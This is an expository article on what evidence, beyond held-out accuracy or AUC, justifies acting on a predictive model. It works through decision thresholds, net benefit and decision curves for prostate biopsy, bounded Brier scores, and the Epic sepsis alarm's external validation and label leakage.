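# Evidence beyond predictive accuracy for certifying that learned models act acceptably

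## What a test score measures and what a decision needs

A learned model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions. A computer selects the rule from a large set by checking how well each one fits past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of an illness, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and carmakers to recognise a cyclist in a camera image. The usual evidence for a model is its score on cases that were not used to train it. Whether anyone may act on the model is a separate question, and research on it is spread across medicine, engineering, statistics and the philosophy of science.

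### Training data and held-out data

The past cases used to make the selection are the training data. Each has an input, such as a patient's age and blood results, and a label, the answer that turned out to be right. A good fit to these cases proves little, because a model that memorises them gets every one right, as the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out, and may have to guess on everything else. A subtler problem is that a rule can fit well by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to a captain who asks each of many archers for a single shot and sends the best one to a competition. If most of the archers are poor, one has probably hit the bullseye by accident, and the captain picks the wrong person. The archers stand for the candidate rules, and the trial shot stands for their fit to the training data.

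Researchers set some cases aside before training and score the finished model on them. A held-out score is any measure of performance on such cases. The practice became the norm after DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what conclusions such scores can support.

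Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's yes-or-no answer is right. A model with 930 right answers on 1,000 held-out patients has an accuracy of 93%. But if only ten of those patients are ill, a rule that labels every patient healthy has an accuracy of 99% and misses all ten.

Most models output a number, and the user decides yes or no. AUC measures how well the numbers rank people. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

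A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 patients each a 20% probability of illness, about 20 of them should be ill. Calibration is separate from AUC. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities makes them too low but doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. A model that gives every patient the average rate of illness is well calibrated but ranks patients no better than chance.

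### How much a held-out score can certify

Suppose a model makes 70 errors on 1,000 held-out cases. The measured error rate is 7%, and what people want to know is the true rate, the one over all the cases that the same source would ever produce. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the distance between the two. For n independent test cases and a model that nobody chose by looking at them,

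P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 1,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate, here between 2.7% and 11.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 cases, or roughly 15,000 if the bound needs to hold in only one direction. *Generalization in Classification* gives the 15,000 figure.

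This is a strong result because it holds for any model, including one that nobody understands, but it weakens when the same cases are reused. If a team fixes twenty models in advance and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases, the margin that covers all twenty at once grows to about 5.8 points. If the team adjusts a model after seeing an earlier result, the cases are no longer fresh and the simple formula no longer applies.

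Many researchers cannot set aside 1,000 cases for testing, so they use cross-validation. They divide the data into K parts (folds), train K times, test each time on the part left out, and average the results. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) examines how much evidence such an average provides. The K results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. If ρ is the correlation between the folds' gaps (the true error minus the measured error in each), the effective number of folds is K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). Ten folds with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent folds.

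Gorriz therefore replaces the average with an upper bound on the true error. In simulations where the true error rate was about 22 to 23%, a bound that allows for dependence between the folds averaged 61% with 50 cases, worse than random guessing, and 26% with 5,000. Two studies can therefore report similar accuracy but provide very different strengths of evidence for it. Even the tightest of these bounds only limits how often the model errs, and people must still decide whether that rate is acceptable.

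The guarantee also depends on assumptions that more test data from the same source cannot check. New cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. This assumption is fragile even for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when a team rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. The labels must also be correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels, but the test accepts only one.

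The assumption that matters most for decisions is that the model has no effect on the world it predicts. Someone who acts on a prediction may change the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces how changes in a model alter decisions and, through them, results. People also react to being scored. In an example from the textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability*, a loan applicant gives up a third credit card after learning that it lowers the score. This raises the score without changing the applicant's chance of repaying the loan.

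### From a probability to an action

A 30% chance of infection is a prediction, which is not enough on its own to decide whether to give the patient an antibiotic. Decision theory separates predictions from actions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) explains that a choice combines beliefs about what is true with utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the expected-utility rule selects the action with the highest sum.

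A patient is either infected or not, and either treated or not, so there are four outcomes. The utilities below are invented, with a healthy, untreated patient set at 100. Side effects subtract 5 points for every treated patient, and an infection subtracts 60 points if untreated or 10 if treated.

| | Infected (probability p) | Not infected (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 85 | 95 |
| Do not treat | 40 | 100 |

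Treating has an expected utility of 85p + 95(1 − p), and not treating has 40p + 100(1 − p). Treatment is at least as good when 45p ≥ 5(1 − p), which means when p is 10% or more. In general, let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (here 85 − 40 = 45) and H the harm of treating someone who does not (100 − 95 = 5). Acting becomes worthwhile at

p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

That probability is the decision threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of B to H. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it in this form and credit it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) shows that when a further diagnostic test is available, there are two thresholds, a lower one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Computer scientists express the same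 rule as a table of costs, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, says to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

The answer most likely to be correct does not always lead to the best decision. When the probability of infection is 30%, a model optimized for accuracy answers "not infected", but treating has an expected utility of 92, compared with 82 for not treating. Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a decision threshold of 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third,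 a health conference.

AUC has the same problem, even though it does not fix a threshold. For a calibrated model, it amounts to an average over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model outputs each score. The model's own outputs therefore determine how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm. Net benefit, a measure from medicine, is instead calculated using the user's threshold.

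Calibration is closer to what a decision needs, because the decision threshold is a probability. If a model halves every probability, its AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 16% risk appears to have an 8% risk and goes untreated. With calibrated predictions, the total utility a user expects equals the total utility the user gets, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) offers this as a reason for following the expected-utility rule at all. However, full calibration is hard to achieve. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), the data needed to correct an existing model without losing accuracy grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

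Where the errors fall also matters. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) warns that an accurate model can still fail on the cases most critical to the decision. In the infection example, if the model predicts a 90% risk for a patient whose true risk is 60%, the large error changes nothing because the doctor treats either way. But if it predicts 8% for a patient whose true risk is 12%, the doctor withholds a worthwhile treatment because of a small error.

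### Values from outside the data

Patient records don't contain the numbers in the table, however many records there are. They can show how often an antibiotic causes nausea, but someone has to judge how bad nausea is compared with a week of fever. If a second patient minds the side effects twice as much, they count for 10 points instead of 5, and the threshold for treatment rises from 10% to 20%. At a predicted risk of 15%, the right action is then to treat the first patient and not the second, even though the model and its held-out score are the same. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula to account for this. When the number for a harm is missing, the right action can't be determined yet. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* describes a system of small language models that names the missing number in such cases instead of choosing an action.

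People often violate the rule, and doctors have found its thresholds implausibly far from those they use in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to double counting. A recurrent blood clot is both the disease that the doctor predicts and the harm that the drug prevents, so the formula can count the same event twice, once as a probability and again as a loss. They correct the formula for such cases. More generally, the calculation is meaningful only if someone first defines the outcomes carefully.

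### What "acceptable" and "certify" can mean

Calling a model's use acceptable may mean only that it does better than the alternative, such as a doctor's unaided judgement, an older formula or doing nothing. Expected utility suits this sense. But it adds up gains and losses over everyone, so small gains for many people can outweigh the deaths of a few, and one may reasonably hold that some harms are intolerable whatever the total. Fairness to those affected is a separate requirement, because the total does not depend on who gains and who loses. A bank, for example, wants few defaults and also has a duty not to discriminate, but its model's training objective may include only the defaults.

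Freiesleben and Zezulka take a similar list from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. A rule for acting on a score should reflect the utilities of the actions, treat the relevant groups fairly, and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules. Standardised tests, for instance, can change what schools teach. In their view, a score can be interpreted correctly even when it is used badly, so a correct interpretation does not by itself justify using the score.

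Statistics cannot determine who may set the standard. When a treatment affects one person, the patient has the best claim to set it. When a hospital installs an alarm on every ward or a state scores every pupil, the harms fall on people who never chose the trade-off, and the choice passes to managers, professional bodies, regulators or legislators. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% also makes this choice, perhaps without noticing.

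To certify a model is to state, on evidence that others can check, that it meets a given requirement under given conditions, for example that its error rate is below 11.3% on cases from a particular source, with 95% confidence. Certifying an action is different, and a corollary in *Dual-Frontier* (2026) is titled "Predictive accuracy does not certify a decision". The paper deals with world models, which predict how an environment responds to what an agent does. It compares a proposed way of acting with a reference way in every world in a stated set of possible worlds. It certifies an improvement only if the proposal does better even in the least favourable world, but failure to certify does not imply that the proposal is harmful.

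A certificate that claims only what the evidence supports can be narrow. *RankCert* (2026), a method for choosing an AI tutor by trying the candidates on simulated learners, certified a choice in under 4% of the settings tested. The paper makes no claim about human learning, fairness, privacy or general safety. The certainty needed to accept a claim also depends on the stakes. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* applies the threshold formula to research results, and under that formula a user needs less certainty as the benefit grows relative to the harm.

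Several kinds of evidence can support a certificate. Behavioural evidence is what people observe a model do on the inputs they give it, including every held-out score. Structural evidence comes from examining how the model computes its answers, as when researchers find that a program for telling wolves from huskies relies on the snow in the picture. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that some faults cannot be detected by any test of outputs. Outcome evidence is what happens to people or things when the model is in use, compared with what would have happened without it. Safety evidence consists of proofs, exposure data such as miles driven, and arguments that serious harm is rare enough. Engineers may assemble these into a safety case.

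## Deciding whom to biopsy: counting the costs of errors

Men with prostate cancer often have a high blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), but most men with a high level have no cancer or only a low-grade tumour that needs no treatment. To check for cancer, a doctor takes tissue from the prostate with a needle. This biopsy is unpleasant and can cause an infection, so researchers have built models that estimate a man's risk of cancer beforehand.

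A comparison of two of these models on men with high PSA found an AUC of 0.67 for Sunnybrook and 0.61 for PCPT, so Sunnybrook ranked the men better. But Sunnybrook was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist could not tell from these figures whether the better ranking made up for the miscalibration, or whether either model was good enough to use.

### Net benefit

Neither AUC nor calibration accounts for how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit puts the two on one scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, compare it to the profit of a merchant who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. The merchant needs an exchange rate to calculate profit, and calculating net benefit likewise requires deciding how many unnecessary biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer.

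To get that rate, one can ask how many men the doctor would biopsy, at most, to find one dangerous cancer. Suppose the answer is ten. The doctor then accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1/9 of a cancer. The same answer sets the decision threshold at 10%. In general, at a threshold of c, a false positive has a weight of c/(1 − c), which is the ratio of harm to benefit in the threshold formula. For N people,

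net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × c / (1 − c).

In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 men have cancer. Each model gives a fixed yes-or-no answer for each man.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 | 450 | 54% | 0.140 | −0.260 |
| Model B | 150 | 180 | 77% | 0.130 | −0.030 |
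| Biopsy everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0.111 | −0.600 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

At the 10% threshold, Model A's 450 unnecessary biopsies offset 50 of the 190 cancers it finds, leaving a net 140 per 1,000 men. This is as good as finding 140 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Model A finds 40 more cancers than Model B but leads to 270 more unnecessary biopsies, which offset 30 of those cancers, so its net result is better by 10 cancers per 1,000 men. By accuracy, however, Model B beats Model A by 23 percentage points, and biopsying nobody beats both, although it finds no cancers.

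At a 50% threshold, each unnecessary biopsy cancels out one cancer found. Net benefit then equals accuracy minus the share of people who are healthy, here 80%, so ranking by net benefit gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

### What the decision curves showed

Doctors and patients differ in their thresholds. A doctor who would do up to 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 5%. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin therefore introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, which compares models over a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the analyst counts the true and false positives and uses them to calculate the net benefit. The graph has a line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. The best strategy for a given person is the one with the highest line at that person's threshold.

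In the invented example, biopsying everyone is best below a threshold of about 3%, Model A is best from there to about 13%, Model B is best from 13% to about 45%, and biopsying nobody is best above that. The lines for the two models cross where 270 unnecessary biopsies are as bad as 40 missed cancers, which is at odds of 40/270, or a probability of 12.9%.

The curves for PCPT and Sunnybrook showed that neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with high PSA unless the threshold was above 30%. A man with a threshold that high would refuse a biopsy even if his risk of cancer were 25%, and few men would do that. Since neither model improved on what doctors could do without it, the difference in AUC was irrelevant to this decision.

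A test that spares many men a biopsy can still be worse than biopsying everyone. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a blood marker for 100 men with high PSA, 25 of whom have a dangerous cancer. If doctors biopsy only the men who test positive, they do 72 biopsies and find 22 of the cancers. They avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers. At a 10% threshold, avoiding those biopsies is worth as much as finding 2.8 cancers, so using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. At a 20% threshold, using the marker is better.

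The test itself can also do harm or cost money. Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would do to find one cancer if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 MRI scans, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit. If Model A needed an MRI scan of every man, its net benefit at 10% would fall from 0.140 to 0.107, just below the 0.111 for biopsying everyone.

Net benefit is estimated from a sample, so small differences are uncertain. Suppose Model A flags every man that Model B flags, plus others. With 1,000 men, Model A's lead in net benefit of 0.010 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.013, so the true difference could be zero or slightly favour Model B. A doctor still has to choose, whereas a scientist testing a hypothesis could withhold judgement. If the two models cost the same to use, Model A is the better choice on this evidence, though the uncertainty is a reason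 to collect more data.

### The costs hidden in common scores

Flores and colleagues collect results that show which costs other scores imply. For a threshold of c, let each false positive cost c and each false negative cost 1 − c. The average cost per person is

L(c) = c × (false positives / N) + (1 − c) × (false negatives / N).

For Model A at a threshold of 10%, L(c) is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.054. Net benefit equals the share of people with the disease minus L(c)/(1 − c), which here is 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14. L(c) and net benefit therefore always rank models the same way on the same patients and at the same threshold. Other scores also depend on L(c), but each uses different values of c.

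Accuracy uses only c = 50% and equals 1 − 2L(50%).

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else. It gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0 to 100%. To see why, take a man with cancer whose predicted risk is s. A doctor who follows the model misses his cancer at every threshold above s, at a cost of 1 − c each time. The sum over those thresholds is

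∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)² / 2,

which is half of his squared error. The calculation for healthy men is similar, so the Brier score is twice the average of L(c) over all thresholds. Log loss, another common score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over people. It corresponds to weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)). This emphasises thresholds near 0 and 100%, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

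AUC also averages over thresholds, but with weights that depend on the model. Hand (2009) derived this result in *Measuring classifier performance*, assuming that users choose the best threshold given the harm of each type of error. Suppose one calibrated model gives most men a risk near 2%, and another gives most men a risk near 20%. The first model's AUC mostly reflects thresholds near 2%, where a missed cancer is treated as about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The second model's AUC mostly reflects thresholds near 20%, where a missed cancer is treated as only about four times as bad. The harm of a missed cancer does not depend on which model a hospital uses, so comparing the models by AUC applies a different standard to each.

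Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that it has been widely adopted. But its original weights are highest where the two errors are about equally serious, so it also needs adjusting for a decision like biopsy.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUC against Hand's criticism, which they think is too optimistic in assuming that users always find the best threshold. If a user instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, regardless of costs, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises. The weights on the costs are also the same for every model. AUC is then a consistent measure of how well a model serves people who ignore their own costs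 when they set a threshold. A doctor who knows that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy has no reason to ignore those costs.

These assumptions affect much of the published research. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers. Among those with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at a general machine-learning conference and 61% at a fairness conference reported accuracy. At the health conference, 79% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues used a second, stronger language model to recheck the relevant papers, and people checked only a handful. The stronger model's output also suggested that nearly all the papers dealt with separate decisions about individuals, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because judging it required more complex reasoning. The survey is therefore good evidence of which scores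 researchers report, but weaker evidence that those scores are wrong for the decisions in question.

### A range of thresholds

Unlike AUC, the Brier score penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking, but choosing between tests by their Brier scores can still lead to the wrong choice. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives an example in which 20% of patients have a condition that is deadly if missed but easy to treat, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. One test detects 95% of the cases but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. A second test detects only half of the cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. The first test is preferable because a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary operation.

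The Brier score is 0.41 for the first test and 0.14 for the second. Lower is better, so the score favors the second test, which misses half of the cases. This happens because most patients are healthy and the score includes many thresholds that no doctor would use. Net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0.169 for the first test and 0.098 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first test higher.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the Brier score by limiting the thresholds it covers. Suppose the plausible thresholds run from 5% to 20%. Predicted risks of 2% and 4% then lead to the same action at every threshold in that range, so the difference between them should not affect the score. Their method raises every prediction below 5% to 5% and lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%. It then calculates the Brier score and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after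 the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average cost over the chosen range. Of Assel and colleagues' two tests, the one that detects more cases now has the better score, 0.12 against 0.18.

Flores and colleagues report that the bounded score ranks all eight strategies in the original comparison in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. Part of their table seems to be mislabelled. A model listed as well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score than one listed as underestimating risk, which should not happen when the two rank patients identically. The figures for the two yes-or-no tests do not have this problem.

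The bounded score is useful when there is no agreed threshold. For example, American guidelines differ on when to recommend tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Their thresholds are an estimated risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3% over five years or a similar period.

Flores and colleagues trained several models on data from a breast-screening consortium and adjusted one of them to do well near a 2% threshold. The adjusted model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. But between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest average cost, about 18% below the rest, so a developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

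The choice of range can also change the result. In the biopsy example, the two models have almost the same average cost between 5% and 20% (0.065 for Model A and 0.066 for Model B), but Model A's is clearly lower between 5% and 15% (0.054 against 0.063). People therefore need to justify the range before they see the results. A single average also hides the point where the best model changes, which a decision curve shows. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends reporting the Brier score together with measures of calibration, ranking and net benefit.

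### When ranking is enough

So far, the decision about one man has not affected the decision about another, but it does if a clinic can do only 100 biopsies a month. Every model then leads to 100 biopsies, and the models differ only in how many cancers those biopsies find. Flores and colleagues show that the model that finds the most cancers also has the lowest total cost, whatever the relative cost of the two errors. Calibration doesn't matter either, because the clinic only needs to know which 100 men have the highest risk. This assumes that at least 100 men would benefit from a biopsy.

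If the number of places is known, the right measure is the number of cases found among that many people. AUC is relevant when the number is still unknown. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?*, accept that AUC treats all models alike in such cases, for example when a bank can investigate only a certain share of its transactions for fraud. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, so investigating 90% of transactions counts as much as investigating 1%. They think this assumption is rarely, if ever, appropriate.

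Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, make a broader case for ranking. They call a model trustworthy for a class of utility functions if no other model can achieve a higher expected utility for any function in the class, once the user has chosen the best threshold for each model. They prove that a model meets this standard if it puts people in the same order as their true risks, provided that the best decision is always to act above some threshold. The model's probabilities can still be wrong. If it halves every risk, for example, a user can halve the threshold and make the same decisions. A calibrated model, however, may rank people no better than chance. Vashistha and Farahi conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they recommend AUC for choosing between models.

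The proof is about perfect ranking, but the recommendation extends to real models, which rank people imperfectly. For these models, a higher AUC does not guarantee a higher utility at a particular threshold. If ties count as half, Model A has an AUC of 0.69 and Model B has 0.76, but Model A is better at a 10% threshold. Vashistha and Farahi also acknowledge that nobody knows what AUC a perfectly ranked model would have on a given task, which makes it hard to test whether a model has reached it.

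Their experiments offer some support. They used American housing data to predict which households owned their homes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a higher AUC than logistic regression, a simpler model (0.797 compared with 0.788), but a lower accuracy at the default threshold (0.731 compared with 0.736). After they tuned the thresholds, the random forest had the higher utility (0.744 compared with 0.739). That gap is about as large as the uncertainty in each figure, although the random forest also did better when they varied the costs.

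Whether calibration matters therefore depends on who sets the threshold and how. A hospital with enough records of its own can find the best threshold for a miscalibrated model, which amounts to recalibrating it. But a urologist who reads "12%" and compares it with a threshold of 10% relies on the 12% being right. Sunnybrook's better ranking might have been more useful after recalibration, but doctors using its stated risks would not have had that benefit.

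### Whose utilities count

Vickers and colleagues say that researchers choosing the thresholds for a decision curve need to know only which thresholds are reasonable, not each patient's preferences. They give the example of a urologist who settles on 5% to 20%. About 5% of 70-year-olds have a high-grade cancer, and nobody would biopsy nearly all 70-year-olds, so a lower threshold makes little sense. About 4% of biopsies lead to an infection, and the urologist thinks the risk of cancer should be higher than that to justify a biopsy. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

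This is a doctor's view of what patients want. It is easy to apply if one model is best across the whole range, because differences between patients don't affect the choice of model. In the invented example they do, because Model A is better for a man with a threshold of 8% and Model B for a man with a threshold of 15% who dislikes medical procedures. A hospital that installs only one model favours one of these men. The urologist also leaves out the financial cost, which another doctor or an insurer might include.

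Flores and colleagues point out that two men may value survival equally but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Net benefit gives each cancer found a value of 1 for both men, although the man who minds the side effects more gains less from treatment. This does not change which model is best at a single threshold, but it matters when someone averages net benefit over several thresholds. L(c) avoids the problem by keeping the harm of an untreated cancer fixed and varying the burden of treatment.

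Researchers also misuse decision curves. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a cancer model that is better than the alternatives only at thresholds of 25% to 50%. Doctors usually biopsy at about 10%, where this model does more harm than biopsying everyone, but some researchers would still recommend using it at the higher thresholds. Choosing the threshold from the results reverses the method, which is supposed to test a model against values people already hold. Other researchers never say which decision the model is for, so readers can't tell which thresholds are reasonable. Some calculate net benefit on the training data without correcting for overfitting, which makes the model look better than it is.

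Even a correct decision curve describes only what would happen if people followed the model. Vickers and colleagues note that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy for a man whose predicted risk is low. They suggest also studying how a model changes actual decisions and patients' outcomes.

### A benchmark for a different outcome

In the prostate example, the held-out cases at least record whether a man has cancer, which is the outcome that matters for the decision. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, study benchmarks that measure something else. They ask whether any two candidates with the same benchmark result would always call for the same action. If not, the benchmark cannot determine the action, and scoring the same results differently cannot change that.

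One of their tests uses JARVIS, a public collection of materials data, and 15 models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. The benchmark ranks the models by their average error on this quantity. The decision is whether a material has a band gap above 1 electronvolt. The band gap affects how well a material conducts electricity, and researchers screen for it when looking for new semiconductors. Mansouri and Arai split the data into two parts 50 times. Each time, they used one part to learn which predicted formation energies went with which band gaps, and the other to test the resulting decisions.

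Deciding by the most common answer among materials with similar predictions gave the wrong decision for 20.3% of materials. Mansouri and Arai then tried a more cautious rule, which made a decision only if all the similar materials in the first part had the same answer and otherwise required the band gap itself. Wrong decisions fell to 0.13%. In all 50 splits, the best model for this rule was not the one with the lowest benchmark error.

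Most of the improvement came from obtaining the missing information. The cautious rule decided only 2.5% of cases from the predictions and required the band gap for the rest. Mansouri and Arai calculate that this is worthwhile if obtaining one band gap costs less than about 21% as much as a wrong decision. Formation energy and the band gap are different properties, so it is unsurprising that the first is a poor guide to the second. The result is still a warning for anyone who chooses a model from a leaderboard. A biopsy model with the wrong balance of errors can be corrected by changing the threshold, but here even a perfect prediction of formation energy could leave the band gap unknown.

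## A hospital sepsis alarm: when the prediction is made

A hospital alarm makes a new prediction every few minutes, whereas a urologist needs one, just before deciding on a biopsy. The alarm's measured performance therefore depends on which of its predictions the testers count. The best-studied example is an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection.

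Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Its early symptoms are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley explains that it is hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Each hour without treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early, so the delay may not explain the whole increase.

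Epic Systems, which sells the record software used by many American hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that multiplies each item from the patient's record by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. One item is whether the patient has been given antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

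### A test by outsiders

An external validation tests a model on patients from a place that had no part in developing it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published one for Epic's model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

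Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At a threshold of six, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but flagged only 843 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flags, was 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients with sepsis, was 12%. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would need to assess about eight patients to find one case.

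Doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients the alarm caught. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports its reply. Epic said that the low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that each hospital should tune the model first. It also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. But a threshold of six is within the range Epic recommended, and the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC.

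Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the disagreement. Singh said Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the American health authorities. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition, but considered that definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

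### Three time windows

Doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, so a prediction can come before the official onset and still be too late to help. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They evaluated the model's scores over three time windows in 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They used the patient's highest score in each window, since an alert goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold.

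The widest window included every prediction up to discharge. The second ended when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third ended either then or at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, whichever came first. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (lactate rises when organs are short of oxygen).

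| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last window, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Its predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert gave doctors almost no information.

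Kamran and colleagues attribute part of the decline to label leakage, in which a model's inputs give away the answer it is supposed to predict. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, the score rises, and the alarm flags a patient the doctor is already treating. In a test on past records, this looks like a correct prediction. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria, so even in the middle window the model had many chances to benefit from leakage.

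The AUC depended on which order Kamran and colleagues used as the cutoff. It was 0.53 when they counted only predictions from before the blood culture, and 0.61, almost as high as in the middle window, when they counted only those from before intravenous fluids. Doctors may order a blood culture only when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make it the order that reveals most about their suspicions.

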